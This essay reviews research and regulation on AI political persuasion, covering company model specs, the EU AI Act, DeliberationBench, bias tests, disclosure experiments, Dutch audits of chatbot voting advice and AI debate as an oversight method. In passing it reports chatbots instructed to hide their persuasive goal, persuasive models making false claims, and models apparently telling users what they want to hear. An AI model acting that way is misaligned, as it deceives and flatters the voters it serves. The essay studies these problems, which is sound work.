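OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that the company does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity as a goal of their own. They should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, within limits, because OpenAI would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The models are therefore designed to argue on behalf of whoever instructs them. The alternative, a chatbot that decided for itself whether rent control was good for people and argued accordingly,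 would be much worse for equality.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), tells Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions by default and generally not to volunteer its own opinions about them. Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and should treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so writing a one-sided essay at a user's request doesn't count as lying. Anthropic therefore assumes that a machine can assert things sincerely, which Monti denies, as do Butlin and Viebahn.

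Citizens can read these documents, but they don't always see the more specific instructions that a company adds to each conversation. According to Lawfare, Anthropic publishes these instructions, while other labs keep theirs private. The documents can also contradict themselves. In a co-written article, Yuval Shany asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers investigating the company (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

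McKenna predicts a more basic difficulty for all such rules. Citizens who disagree about a policy will often disagree about whether an AI has described it fairly, so they will argue about the rules too. Suppose a health service uses a chatbot to recommend a new vaccine, under a rule that persuasive AI must tell the truth and present a fair balance of arguments. People who think the vaccine does more harm than good will say that the chatbot breaks the rule.

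### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban applies only if four things are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
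3. Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The law covers those who supply such a system as well as those who use it, much as McKenna proposes. It also partly drops the requirement of intention, because an effect is enough, and the Act's preamble states that nobody needs to have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" lets a company argue that its chatbot became manipulative by accident.

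Suppose the rent campaign knows that the 15% figure covers only some buildings, but tells its chatbot to apply it to the whole city. That is deceptive, and it may impair a voter's ability to decide. It would be hard to prove that the figure changed any particular person's vote, and harder still to prove harm. If voters reject the cap, a regulator trying to show that this did significant harm would have to decide whether the cap was a good idea, which was the question on the ballot.

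The ban suits other cases better. If a chatbot told voters in one district the wrong polling day, they would lose their votes, and people could recognise that harm whatever they thought of rent control. Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. That ban might cover a chatbot that preyed on tenants facing eviction, but it also requires significant harm, and most unfair political persuasion would probably not meet that threshold.

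### Which standards carry over?

The table applies the six standards to the campaign's chatbot.

| Standard | What changes | What fairness requires |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Nothing | The chatbot gives the 15% figure for the right buildings and doesn't imply evidence it lacks |
| Sincerity | Passes to the operator | The campaign stops its chatbot from using arguments it would not make itself |
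| Openness about purpose | Passes to the operator | The campaign says that it runs the chatbot and chose its conclusion |
| Answerability to challenge | Needs restating | The chatbot shows its grounds, and a named person corrects its errors |
| Respect for judgement | Needs restating | The chatbot mentions the tenants who gained and doesn't exploit fear, whatever anyone intended |
| Equal opportunity to influence | Nothing, but it applies to more people | Neither rich donors nor the owners of popular chatbots decide which arguments voters hear |

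The standard of respect for judgement needs restating for machines because Noggle's definition of manipulation depends on the manipulator's beliefs, and when a machine persuades, there may be no manipulator. Anthropic's rule and Article 5 both avoid this problem by describing techniques and their effects. The drawback is that a chatbot could break the restated standard by repeating a misleading story, even though a canvasser who passes on the same story in good faith is not manipulating anyone by Noggle's definition.

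No campaign runs a general chatbot, so the operator's duties fall to its developer. OpenAI can disclose the rules it gives ChatGPT and correct errors that people report. But neither OpenAI nor anyone else could vouch for each sentence Adam Johnson read about his senator.

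## Can an AI's influence be judged by its results?

Nobody can check every sentence that a popular chatbot writes about a senator or a rent cap, but researchers can measure what people believe after talking to it. They could then judge the chatbot's influence by those beliefs, without working out how each argument persuaded people. But citizens who disagree about rent control also disagree about what a good adviser would lead them to believe.

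### Deliberative polls

One possible standard is the change of opinion in a *deliberative poll*, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens about a set of proposals and give them briefing materials meant to be balanced. The citizens discuss the proposals in small, structured groups with people who may disagree with them, and question experts with competing views. The organisers then repeat the survey. They want to know what the public would think if everyone had the time and information to consider the issue properly.

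Deliberative polls can change opinions a good deal. According to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, support for joining the euro rose from 45% to 56% during a Danish poll in 2000, while opposition rose from 37% to 43%. Both sides gained because nearly all the undecided participants made up their minds.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose that an AI's influence is more likely to be good if it moves people in the same direction as a deliberative poll. They call this a procedural standard. People who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change minds about it.

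### What DeliberationBench found

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. The proposals included a wealth tax, ranked choice voting and more nuclear power, but more than half were about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should use people's past conversations.

They then recruited 4,088 other Americans and randomly assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. About three quarters discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their assigned topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

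Among people who discussed their topic, ratings moved by an average of 0.94 on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, including the small changes people make when they answer a question twice, so they are not comparable with the effects in persuasion experiments.

The main result is that proposals that had gained support in the original polls also tended to gain support, on average, after AI conversations. If there were no real association, a result this strong would occur about 2% of the time for the political proposals and 1% of the time for the others. Among people who had talked about travel, there was no sign of an association.

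Those probabilities do not show how close the match was. If the researchers treated every proposal as a separate data point, the probabilities would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.4 would mean that the shifts in the polls account for only about a sixth of the variation in the shifts after AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the true relationship may be stronger, because random error in both sets of data weakens the measured correlation.

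The six models influenced people in much the same way. They differed noticeably on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, and that difference could easily be due to chance. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have missed moderate differences. Participants liked some models much more than others, and rated GPT-5 as less compelling and enjoyable than most, but this seems to have made little difference to how their views changed.

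During the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans on the political proposals shrank by 0.31 points, but after AI conversations it was practically unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models told users what they wanted to hear, but have not tested this.

They conclude that the models have "broadly epistemically desirable effects": roughly, that people's views tend to be better founded afterwards. They present this as an initial case for the models, not as proof.

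### The right direction for the wrong reasons

An AI could invent a study of wind power's costs and raise support for wind power as much as a deliberative poll did. The benchmark would give it the same score as an AI that had explained the costs correctly. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that models could move people the right way with faulty or one-sided arguments. They therefore want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether an AI increases belief in true information and represents different views fairly.

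The comparison also depends on deliberative polls changing minds for good reasons, which Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge they assume. Some evidence supports this assumption. *Deliberative Distortions?*, an analysis of 21 polls, found no strong or routine tendency for groups to converge on one view, become more extreme, or adopt the opinions of their socially advantaged members. But that finding would not rule out a slant in briefing materials that every group had read.

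A bias that polls and AI share is a more serious problem, because it could produce the main result by itself. If both pushed people slightly to the left on everything, support for a wealth tax would rise in both, and support for another proposal, cutting the corporate tax rate, would fall in both. The shifts would match even if nobody had heard a good reason to change their mind.

There is some reason to suspect a shared bias. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, found that participants in deliberative polls tended to move towards more cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist views. Their sample was small and left out questions on which opinion had not changed. The clearest shifts were on factual statements, so participants may have changed their views because they learned something. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that any choice of briefing materials involves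 some bias. But a left-wing slant seems a poor explanation for the match on chatbot proposals, since many have no obvious left or right side.

Averages can hide people whom the AI misled. If the AI moves 80 people up by two points and 20 down by three, the average rises by one point, the same as if everybody had moved up by one. The 20 may have believed something false. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, make a related point about deliberation, which can move everyone in parallel or change who agrees with whom. Hewitt and colleagues found a positive association within each party and among people with different initial views, which makes it less likely that the AI helped one large group at another's expense but tells us little about individuals.

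An AI can also push people the wrong way on several individual proposals even when the correlation across all 65 is positive. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating any large divergence separately, especially one that would benefit the company that made the model. They acknowledge that the AI may sometimes be right and the poll wrong, which is one reason they do not want developers to train models to match the polls.

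The researchers did not instruct these models to persuade. In the political conversations, they told the models only to keep their name and maker secret, and they encouraged participants to treat the models as discussion partners. The results are therefore evidence about general chatbots rather than chatbots that a campaign has set up to persuade voters.

### Do people learn anything?

A more direct way to judge an AI by its results is to test whether people believe more true things after using it. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,147 people in the UK rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, leaving the other two for comparison.

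Researching with a chatbot increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones by almost the same amount as researching with a search engine. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned. But the researchers tested belief in a fixed set of statements, so they would not have noticed if people had picked up other falsehoods during the conversation. Their result therefore does not necessarily contradict the *Science* study, in which the most persuasive AI systems made many more false claims.

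People who researched a topic also moved towards progressive views on it, again by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or looked things up themselves. So a leftward shift after talking to a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot is biased. Perhaps the facts on these topics favoured progressive views, or both tools drew on the same slanted material.

Results from the United States are similar. Taylor and Richey found in *AI chatbots and political learning* that people who asked ChatGPT about crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no help, but about as much as people who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped voters answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident. That is encouraging,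 because in the puzzle experiments, talking to an AI made people much more confident but no more accurate.

### Who tests for even-handedness?

Other tests examine a chatbot's answers instead of its effect on people. Developers have run some of these tests, partly to check whether their models follow the companies' written rules.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as two essays defending the Democratic and Republican approaches to healthcare. A Claude model judged whether the answers in each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. For even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's own two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it published the test so that others could repeat it, and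 GPT-5's judgements of even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, some neutral and some politically loaded. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, though emotionally charged questions still produced moderate bias. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand concerned a contested political question, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

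Outsiders have reached less favorable conclusions. In the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models about 30 political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in more than 90%. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.

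*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test under different conditions and found that the result depended heavily on the instructions and questions. The last row of the table leaves out questions on which fewer than 30% of either party's supporters took the side attributed to them, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8: left-leaning arguments only |
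|---|---|---|
| Schaul's original test | 80% | 43% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of Schaul's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Without the instructions or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The shorter answers had little room for a second side. But an answer can give both sides and still favour one. Under a stricter scoring system, about 73% of GPT-5.5's answers in the last row favoured the left at least slightly, although most of them took right-leaning arguments seriously.

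### Balance and accuracy

An AI could write our voter two equally long and polished essays, one for the rent cap and one against it, and invent a study in each. The pair would look balanced, but both essays would mislead her. Factual errors are common enough for this to matter. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 36% of the answers four chatbots gave about elections contained at least one error.

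Accuracy can also make an answer less balanced. If a chatbot correctly reports that most academic economists do not think rent control improves affordable housing, its case against rent control will contain stronger evidence on that point than its case in favor. A test that rewards equally strong evidence on both sides could penalize the chatbot for being accurate. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* raises the same problem for topics where one side's position conflicts with scientific consensus.

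Balance is more appropriate when people disagree over values, as they do about what a city owes future renters. To answer the voter's whole question well, a chatbot has to be balanced about that disagreement and accurate about the housing supply, often in the same paragraph.

### What can a score tell a voter?

These measures assess the adviser, so our voter can use them even if she cannot judge the arguments about the cap. She can prefer a chatbot that has left other people better informed and usually presents both sides. But she has to trust the testers, and their results don't show whether a particular figure is right.

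Good average results may not hold for a particular citizen's question or country. Miyazaki and Hall tested five models with invented Japanese voters. When the voters held left-leaning views, all five tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties took identical positions on the issues. Miyazaki and Hall trace this to the information available to the models. A test on American controversies would not have revealed the tendency, and asking a second chatbot would not have helped, because all five models shared it.

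A bad score may be more useful to a citizen than a good one. Kroner Dale and colleagues treat a correlation of zero or below with deliberative polls as a cause for concern, though they do not consider a perfect match ideal. A model could match the polls because both share a bias, but one that regularly moved people in the opposite direction from the polls would need a good explanation.

She also has to check that the score is for the chatbot she is using. Anthropic applies its standards of even-handedness to Claude on its own platforms but, within its usage policy, lets organisations that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own views. A chatbot might therefore not behave as the test suggests, even if it runs on the model that was tested.

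## Do labels and warnings help people judge AI persuasion?

A label or warning reaches a voter during her own conversation with a chatbot, whereas a test score comes from other people's conversations. She could learn from the label or warning that she is talking to a machine, who runs it, or which opinion its operator wants her to hold.

The main reason to expect labels and warnings to help comes from research on advertising. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) pointed out that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how they use that knowledge to cope with persuasion. For example, a shopper who realises that the sales assistant earns a commission may take "that coat really suits you" less seriously. Researchers often use the model to predict that people resist more once they recognise an attempt to persuade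 them. But resisting is only one way to cope. The shopper could also look in the mirror more carefully and decide that the coat does suit her.

### Telling people that it is an AI

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an argument written by GPT-4o for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about the author.

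Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no detectable difference overall, though about nine in ten people who saw one believed it. Given the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced the effect by at most about 2 points compared with no label. Gallegos and colleagues had chosen policies on which few people held firm views so that any effect of the labels would be easier to find. Older participants, however, were less persuaded by a message labeled "AI" than by one labeled "human".

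*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if a label attributed them to AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports that labels also made content seem less accurate. But an argument that people rate poorly may still change their minds.

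In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations. In the last week of July, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The researchers reused the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in the *Science* study and chose policies on which that study had found relatively large effects. They presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

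One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner that stayed on screen. The third group's card also stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions, including an order not to admit its goal.

| What participants saw | Shift in percentage points | Knew it was an AI |
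|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 | 98% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 99% |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 | 99% |

According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the label failed because it gave people almost no new information. Nearly everyone in the group without a label knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of that group even falsely remembered seeing a label. People did not overlook the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards.

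This can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't fit the written messages. Only 31% of people who saw those messages without a label thought an AI had written them, so the label must have been news to many who saw it, yet it made no difference. Perhaps people don't see AI authorship as a reason to doubt a policy argument, or the word "expert" in the label may have reassured them.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

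Disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions cut its effect roughly in half. Of the people who saw this disclosure, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no disclosure. People who saw the disclosure also found the conversation more manipulative and the campaign's methods less acceptable, though they were not significantly angrier.

The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure had this effect. Participants learned that the chatbot had a side, how it would argue, and that somebody had ordered it to hide its goal. That order alone would make most people suspicious, and an honest campaign would have no such order to disclose. A plain statement such as "this chatbot argues against the rent cap" might therefore have a smaller effect.

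A warning can also help without describing any particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had participants talk to an AI that tried to change their views. They first warned some participants that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%.

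The results of each experiment alone are less striking. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy, and the general warning reduced the change by 1.81 points. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. The general warning reduced the change by 3.23 points, but the margin of error ran from a reduction of 6.51 to an increase of 0.04, so this result alone falls just short of statistical significance. A more specific warning, which also stated the side the AI would take, reduced the change by a similar 3.50 points.

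The 48% is also an average of percentages, which can look large where people without a warning moved little. The average reduction was 2.06 points, while people without a warning moved by 8.42. That looks closer to a quarter than a half, though the two averages may weight the topics differently. Some of the 8.42 points may not be persuasion, because the AI nearly always argued against people's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway.

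Still, the effect was consistent in direction, and it is worthwhile for a warning that takes a few seconds to read. An earlier general notice failed in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic beliefs, but it said only that AI systems may be biased. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentions motives, which people need to know about according to the persuasion knowledge model.

### More discerning, or only harder to move?

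Both studies measured how much people changed their views, and neither compared sound arguments with unsound ones. So a label or warning that makes people resist every argument would look as successful in these results as one that helps them tell good arguments from bad.

Suppose a chatbot gives half its users a sound argument about the rent cap and the other half an unsound one, and each argument shifts opinions by 12 points. Researchers then test three warnings, and each cuts the average shift to 6 points.

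| Condition | Shift after sound argument | Shift after unsound argument | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Warning A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Warning B | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Warning C | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Warning A makes people harder to persuade but no more discerning. Warning B is the one a regulator should want. Warning C does harm, which a warning could do by making people suspicious of statistics while leaving them open to anecdotes. All three would look equally good to someone who read only the last column.

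Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a language model with web search to fact-check their chatbot's 12,681 claims and rated 95.7% of them accurate. If the disclosure had only made people reject the inaccurate claims, and those were as persuasive as the others, the shift would have fallen from 12.6 points to about 12.1. It fell to 6.3, which suggests that people gave less weight to accurate claims too.

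That may have been reasonable. The disclosure gives a voter reason to distrust her impression that all the evidence points one way, since a one-sided adviser could have picked only the studies that agreed. But it gives her no reason to think that any of those studies is wrong, or to dismiss an argument about future renters that she can assess for herself. If she halves the weight of everything she hears, she will probably still put too much trust in the selection of studies and too little in the moral argument.

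The extra arguing back doesn't show whether the disclosure helped people judge the arguments either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people whether they had looked for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, which could make them more discerning, and whether they had argued against its points in their heads, which people can do with any argument they dislike. Their answers depended heavily on their existing views. Someone completely opposed to a policy scored about one point higher on this seven-point scale than someone neutral, around twice the effect of the disclosure.

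Orchinik and Rand found that people's overall trust in AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100 after their warning, a change that could easily be due to chance. They take this as a sign that the warning is at least partly targeted at persuasion, which seems right. But the warning could still lead people to reject a chatbot's good arguments, even if they trust AI as much as before. The researchers call for research on making people more discerning instead of more sceptical.

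According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but that strong arguments partly made up for this. If the label weakened poorly argued corrections more than well-argued ones, people were showing some discernment. But the label also made people less willing to accept corrections, which is a bad result if the corrections were true.

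### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. This kind of disclosure made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

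The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that a chatbot's notice must make clear that users are not dealing with a human. One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not. The guidelines also call for reminders in riskier situations. Their examples include financial, legal and health advice, but not political advice. Providers may leave out the notice if there is almost no doubt that people are dealing with an AI.

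Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as managing correspondence, must also disclose whom they are acting for. If this covers a chatbot that texts voters, the chatbot would have to name the campaign behind it.

Article 50 separately requires a label on published text about matters of public interest if AI wrote it. The rule does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign could have AI write an article about the rent cap and publish it without a label, as long as someone competent had checked the facts. This exception is sensible because readers can still hold somebody responsible.

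The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. Every political advertisement must be labelled as such and include the names of its sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, as well as the election or referendum it concerns. Sponsors must supply this information truthfully. If a publisher finds that the information is wrong and can't quickly correct it, it must withdraw the advertisement.

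Rauchfleisch and Jungherr state that this regulation does not govern AI chatbots, and suggest it as a model for rules that would. The regulation defines political advertising as messages spread "by any means", which a lawyer might argue includes chatbots. But the European Commission's draft *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) says that the labelling duties apply when somebody provides an advertising service. A party that built and ran its own chatbot might not be buying such a service, and a general chatbot's unpaid answer to a voter's question doesn't look like advertising.

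Even if the regulation covered chatbots, a sponsor's name would not always reveal the sponsor's purpose. Our voter could guess what the City Landlords' Association thinks of the rent cap, but Neighbours for Fair Housing could be on either side. Participants in the British experiment had some idea that a campaign was involved, but without the fuller disclosure their views still shifted by about 13 points.

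### False, ignored and worn-out disclosures

A campaign that discloses its chatbot's purpose can expect to be less persuasive and less liked. The campaigns with the most to hide therefore have the strongest reason to say nothing or to state a false purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise this problem and want disclosures of purpose to be legally binding and open to audit.

Partial compliance with a disclosure law can also mislead people about the chatbots that disclose nothing. Suppose 10 of every 100 chatbots secretly favour one side. If the law makes eight of them disclose it, only two of the remaining 92 are slanted, and a voter can reasonably be a little less wary of a chatbot with no disclosure. If only two comply, eight of the remaining 98 are slanted, which is hardly better than before. A voter who took the missing disclosure as a sign of neutrality would then be easier to mislead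 than if the law had never existed.

A general warning doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. But if every chatbot carries it, a citizen can't use it to decide which ones to doubt. Suppose she has ten conversations, eight with sound arguments and two with unsound ones, and the warning has the same effect as Warning A in the table. She loses 6 points of justified change in each of the eight, or 48 in total, and avoids a total of 12 points of unjustified change in the other two. The warning would do her more good than harm only if most of the arguments she heard were unsound.

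Political opponents can also misuse warnings. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warning worked against a truthful chatbot, so a campaign could spread similar warnings about any chatbot whose answers it disliked.

People may also fail to take in a disclosure. In the British experiment, only 79.1% of those who were shown the chatbot's purpose remembered it, despite the ten-second wait and the permanent banner. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who took it in, compared with about 6.7 points among everyone shown it. Outside an experiment, few people would spend ten seconds on a notice, and those who did might decide not to talk to the chatbot. The experiment could not measure that choice because participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation.

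Nobody has tested whether these disclosures keep working once people are used to them. Each participant saw a disclosure for only one conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that its effect may weaken with repetition. The European Commission's guidelines call this danger "banner blindness". Reminders make the problem worse, but without them people may forget during a long conversation that the chatbot is arguing for one side. A notice that appeared only when an operator had told the chatbot to argue for something would probably lose its effect more slowly than a permanent one, because people would see it less often and would learn something from it when they did.

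## Can institutions or rival AI advisers do the checking?

A voter who is warned about her chatbot still has to test its claims herself. Auditors, fact-checkers, a citizens' assembly or a second AI that argues against the first could do some of this checking for her. But she would then have to trust them, so this helps only if their work is easier to judge than the chatbot's.

### Asking the same question hundreds of times

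In October 2025, a week before a parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat as voting aids. According to its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), staff used statements from two established Dutch voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, to build profiles of imaginary voters whose answers fitted a particular party. They asked each chatbot for the three best parties for each profile, then checked whether the advice matched the profile's party. The test used 200 profiles per party, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* (2025).

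Chatbots matching voter profiles to parties put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV came first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. These two parties would have come first in about 13% of cases if all fifteen parties had equally many profiles and the chatbots matched every profile correctly. The chatbots seldom put D66 first, which went on to win the most votes.

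The authority calls this a vacuum cleaner effect, because one party on each side drew in most of the profiles near it. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a system that works by statistical prediction may pick a large party as a safe choice. That is a bad way to advise someone who has just explained her views, though it would be a reasonable way to guess how a stranger votes, since large parties have more voters. The chatbots almost never recommended the Christian Democrats, for example, even when a profile matched that party exactly.

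In March 2026, before the municipal elections, the authority tested five chatbots, this time including Claude. When the chatbots named a first choice, it was a local party in 1% of cases, although local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous elections (Welingelichte Kringen's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP*). The authority suspects the training data contained little about local parties. Developers had said they were taking steps to stop their chatbots giving voting advice, but the chatbots withheld it in only 7% of requests (Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies*).

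Users can't see any of this in a single conversation. A left-wing voter who is told that GroenLinks-PvdA suits her has no reason to be surprised, because she agrees with much of its programme and the chatbot can explain why it suits her. Voters closer to the Socialist Party or the Party for the Animals may get the same recommendation, but each voter sees only her own.

The municipal figures show how much comparing answers helps. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that her chatbot neglects local parties as badly as the ones in the test, and that otherwise it would put a local party first 36% of the time. If it recommends a national party, her estimate should rise only to about 15%, because a fair chatbot would do the same 64% of the time and a skewed one 99%. If ten randomly chosen voters compare answers and all were recommended national parties, it should rise to about 90%. Past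 vote shares are only a rough standard of fairness, but the gap between 1% and 36% is wide enough to allow for a large error in that standard.

### What an audit leaves out

The Dutch tests checked which parties the chatbots recommended, but not the reasons they gave. An imaginary voter who answers a list of statements is also not much like Adam Johnson, who spent hours talking through his ballot. A citizen who relies on the results has to trust that the authority built its profiles properly, that the voting aids described the parties' positions correctly, and that the chatbot has not changed since the test. She can look into the voting aids' accuracy, because they publish how they work.

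Chatbots in other countries have similar problems. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular chatbots favoured certain Danish parties when asked whom to vote for. In the week of the American midterms, McQue (2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

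People can find an error in an AI system without having the power to correct it. Before the Dutch municipal elections, people built local voting aids on top of language models, and some recommended parties that were not standing. The creator of one, which ran on Claude, took it offline. When a member of parliament asked who could act against such tools, the interior minister answered that no Dutch body had the authority (Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026)). He had spoken to AI companies, partly because of the 2025 test, and was considering whether the government should have a role at all, given that it is supposed to stay neutral in elections.

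Brazil's electoral court went further in March 2026 and banned chatbot voting advice. Erikson would prefer independent audits to a ban, since chatbots can help people who find party programmes hard to follow. Few voters would read an audit, but newspapers would report the results, as they did in the Netherlands. Erikson also suggests that governments could make companies hire their own auditors. That would be quicker than setting up a new agency, though an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

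### Two AI systems and a judge

An opposing AI could do some of the checking during the conversation. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two systems take turns arguing for different answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge does not have to find them alone.

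Suppose one AI tells our voter that San Francisco's landlords cut the city's rental supply by 15%. A rival AI replies that the figure covers only some small buildings, and quotes the passage in the study that shows this. She now has one passage to check, instead of the about 37 claims from a conversation with a single persuasive AI.

Irving and colleagues thought that refuting a lie would usually be easier than telling one. Their main experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each picture. Two debating programs, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, chose which pixels to reveal. The judge identified 88.9% of the digits correctly, compared with 59.4% when the six pixels were chosen at random.

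In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with human judges, who had to answer questions about stories they had not read. Two language models that had read the stories argued for different answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having a model write several arguments and using the one that another model rated most convincing. The *Science* study might lead one to expect the opposite, since its more persuasive systems made more false claims, but such claims do less damage when an equally persuasive opponent can answer them.

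In that experiment, the debaters could quote from the story, and the software marked for the judges which quotations were genuine. Voters lack this advantage because arguments about rents have no single text that both sides accept.

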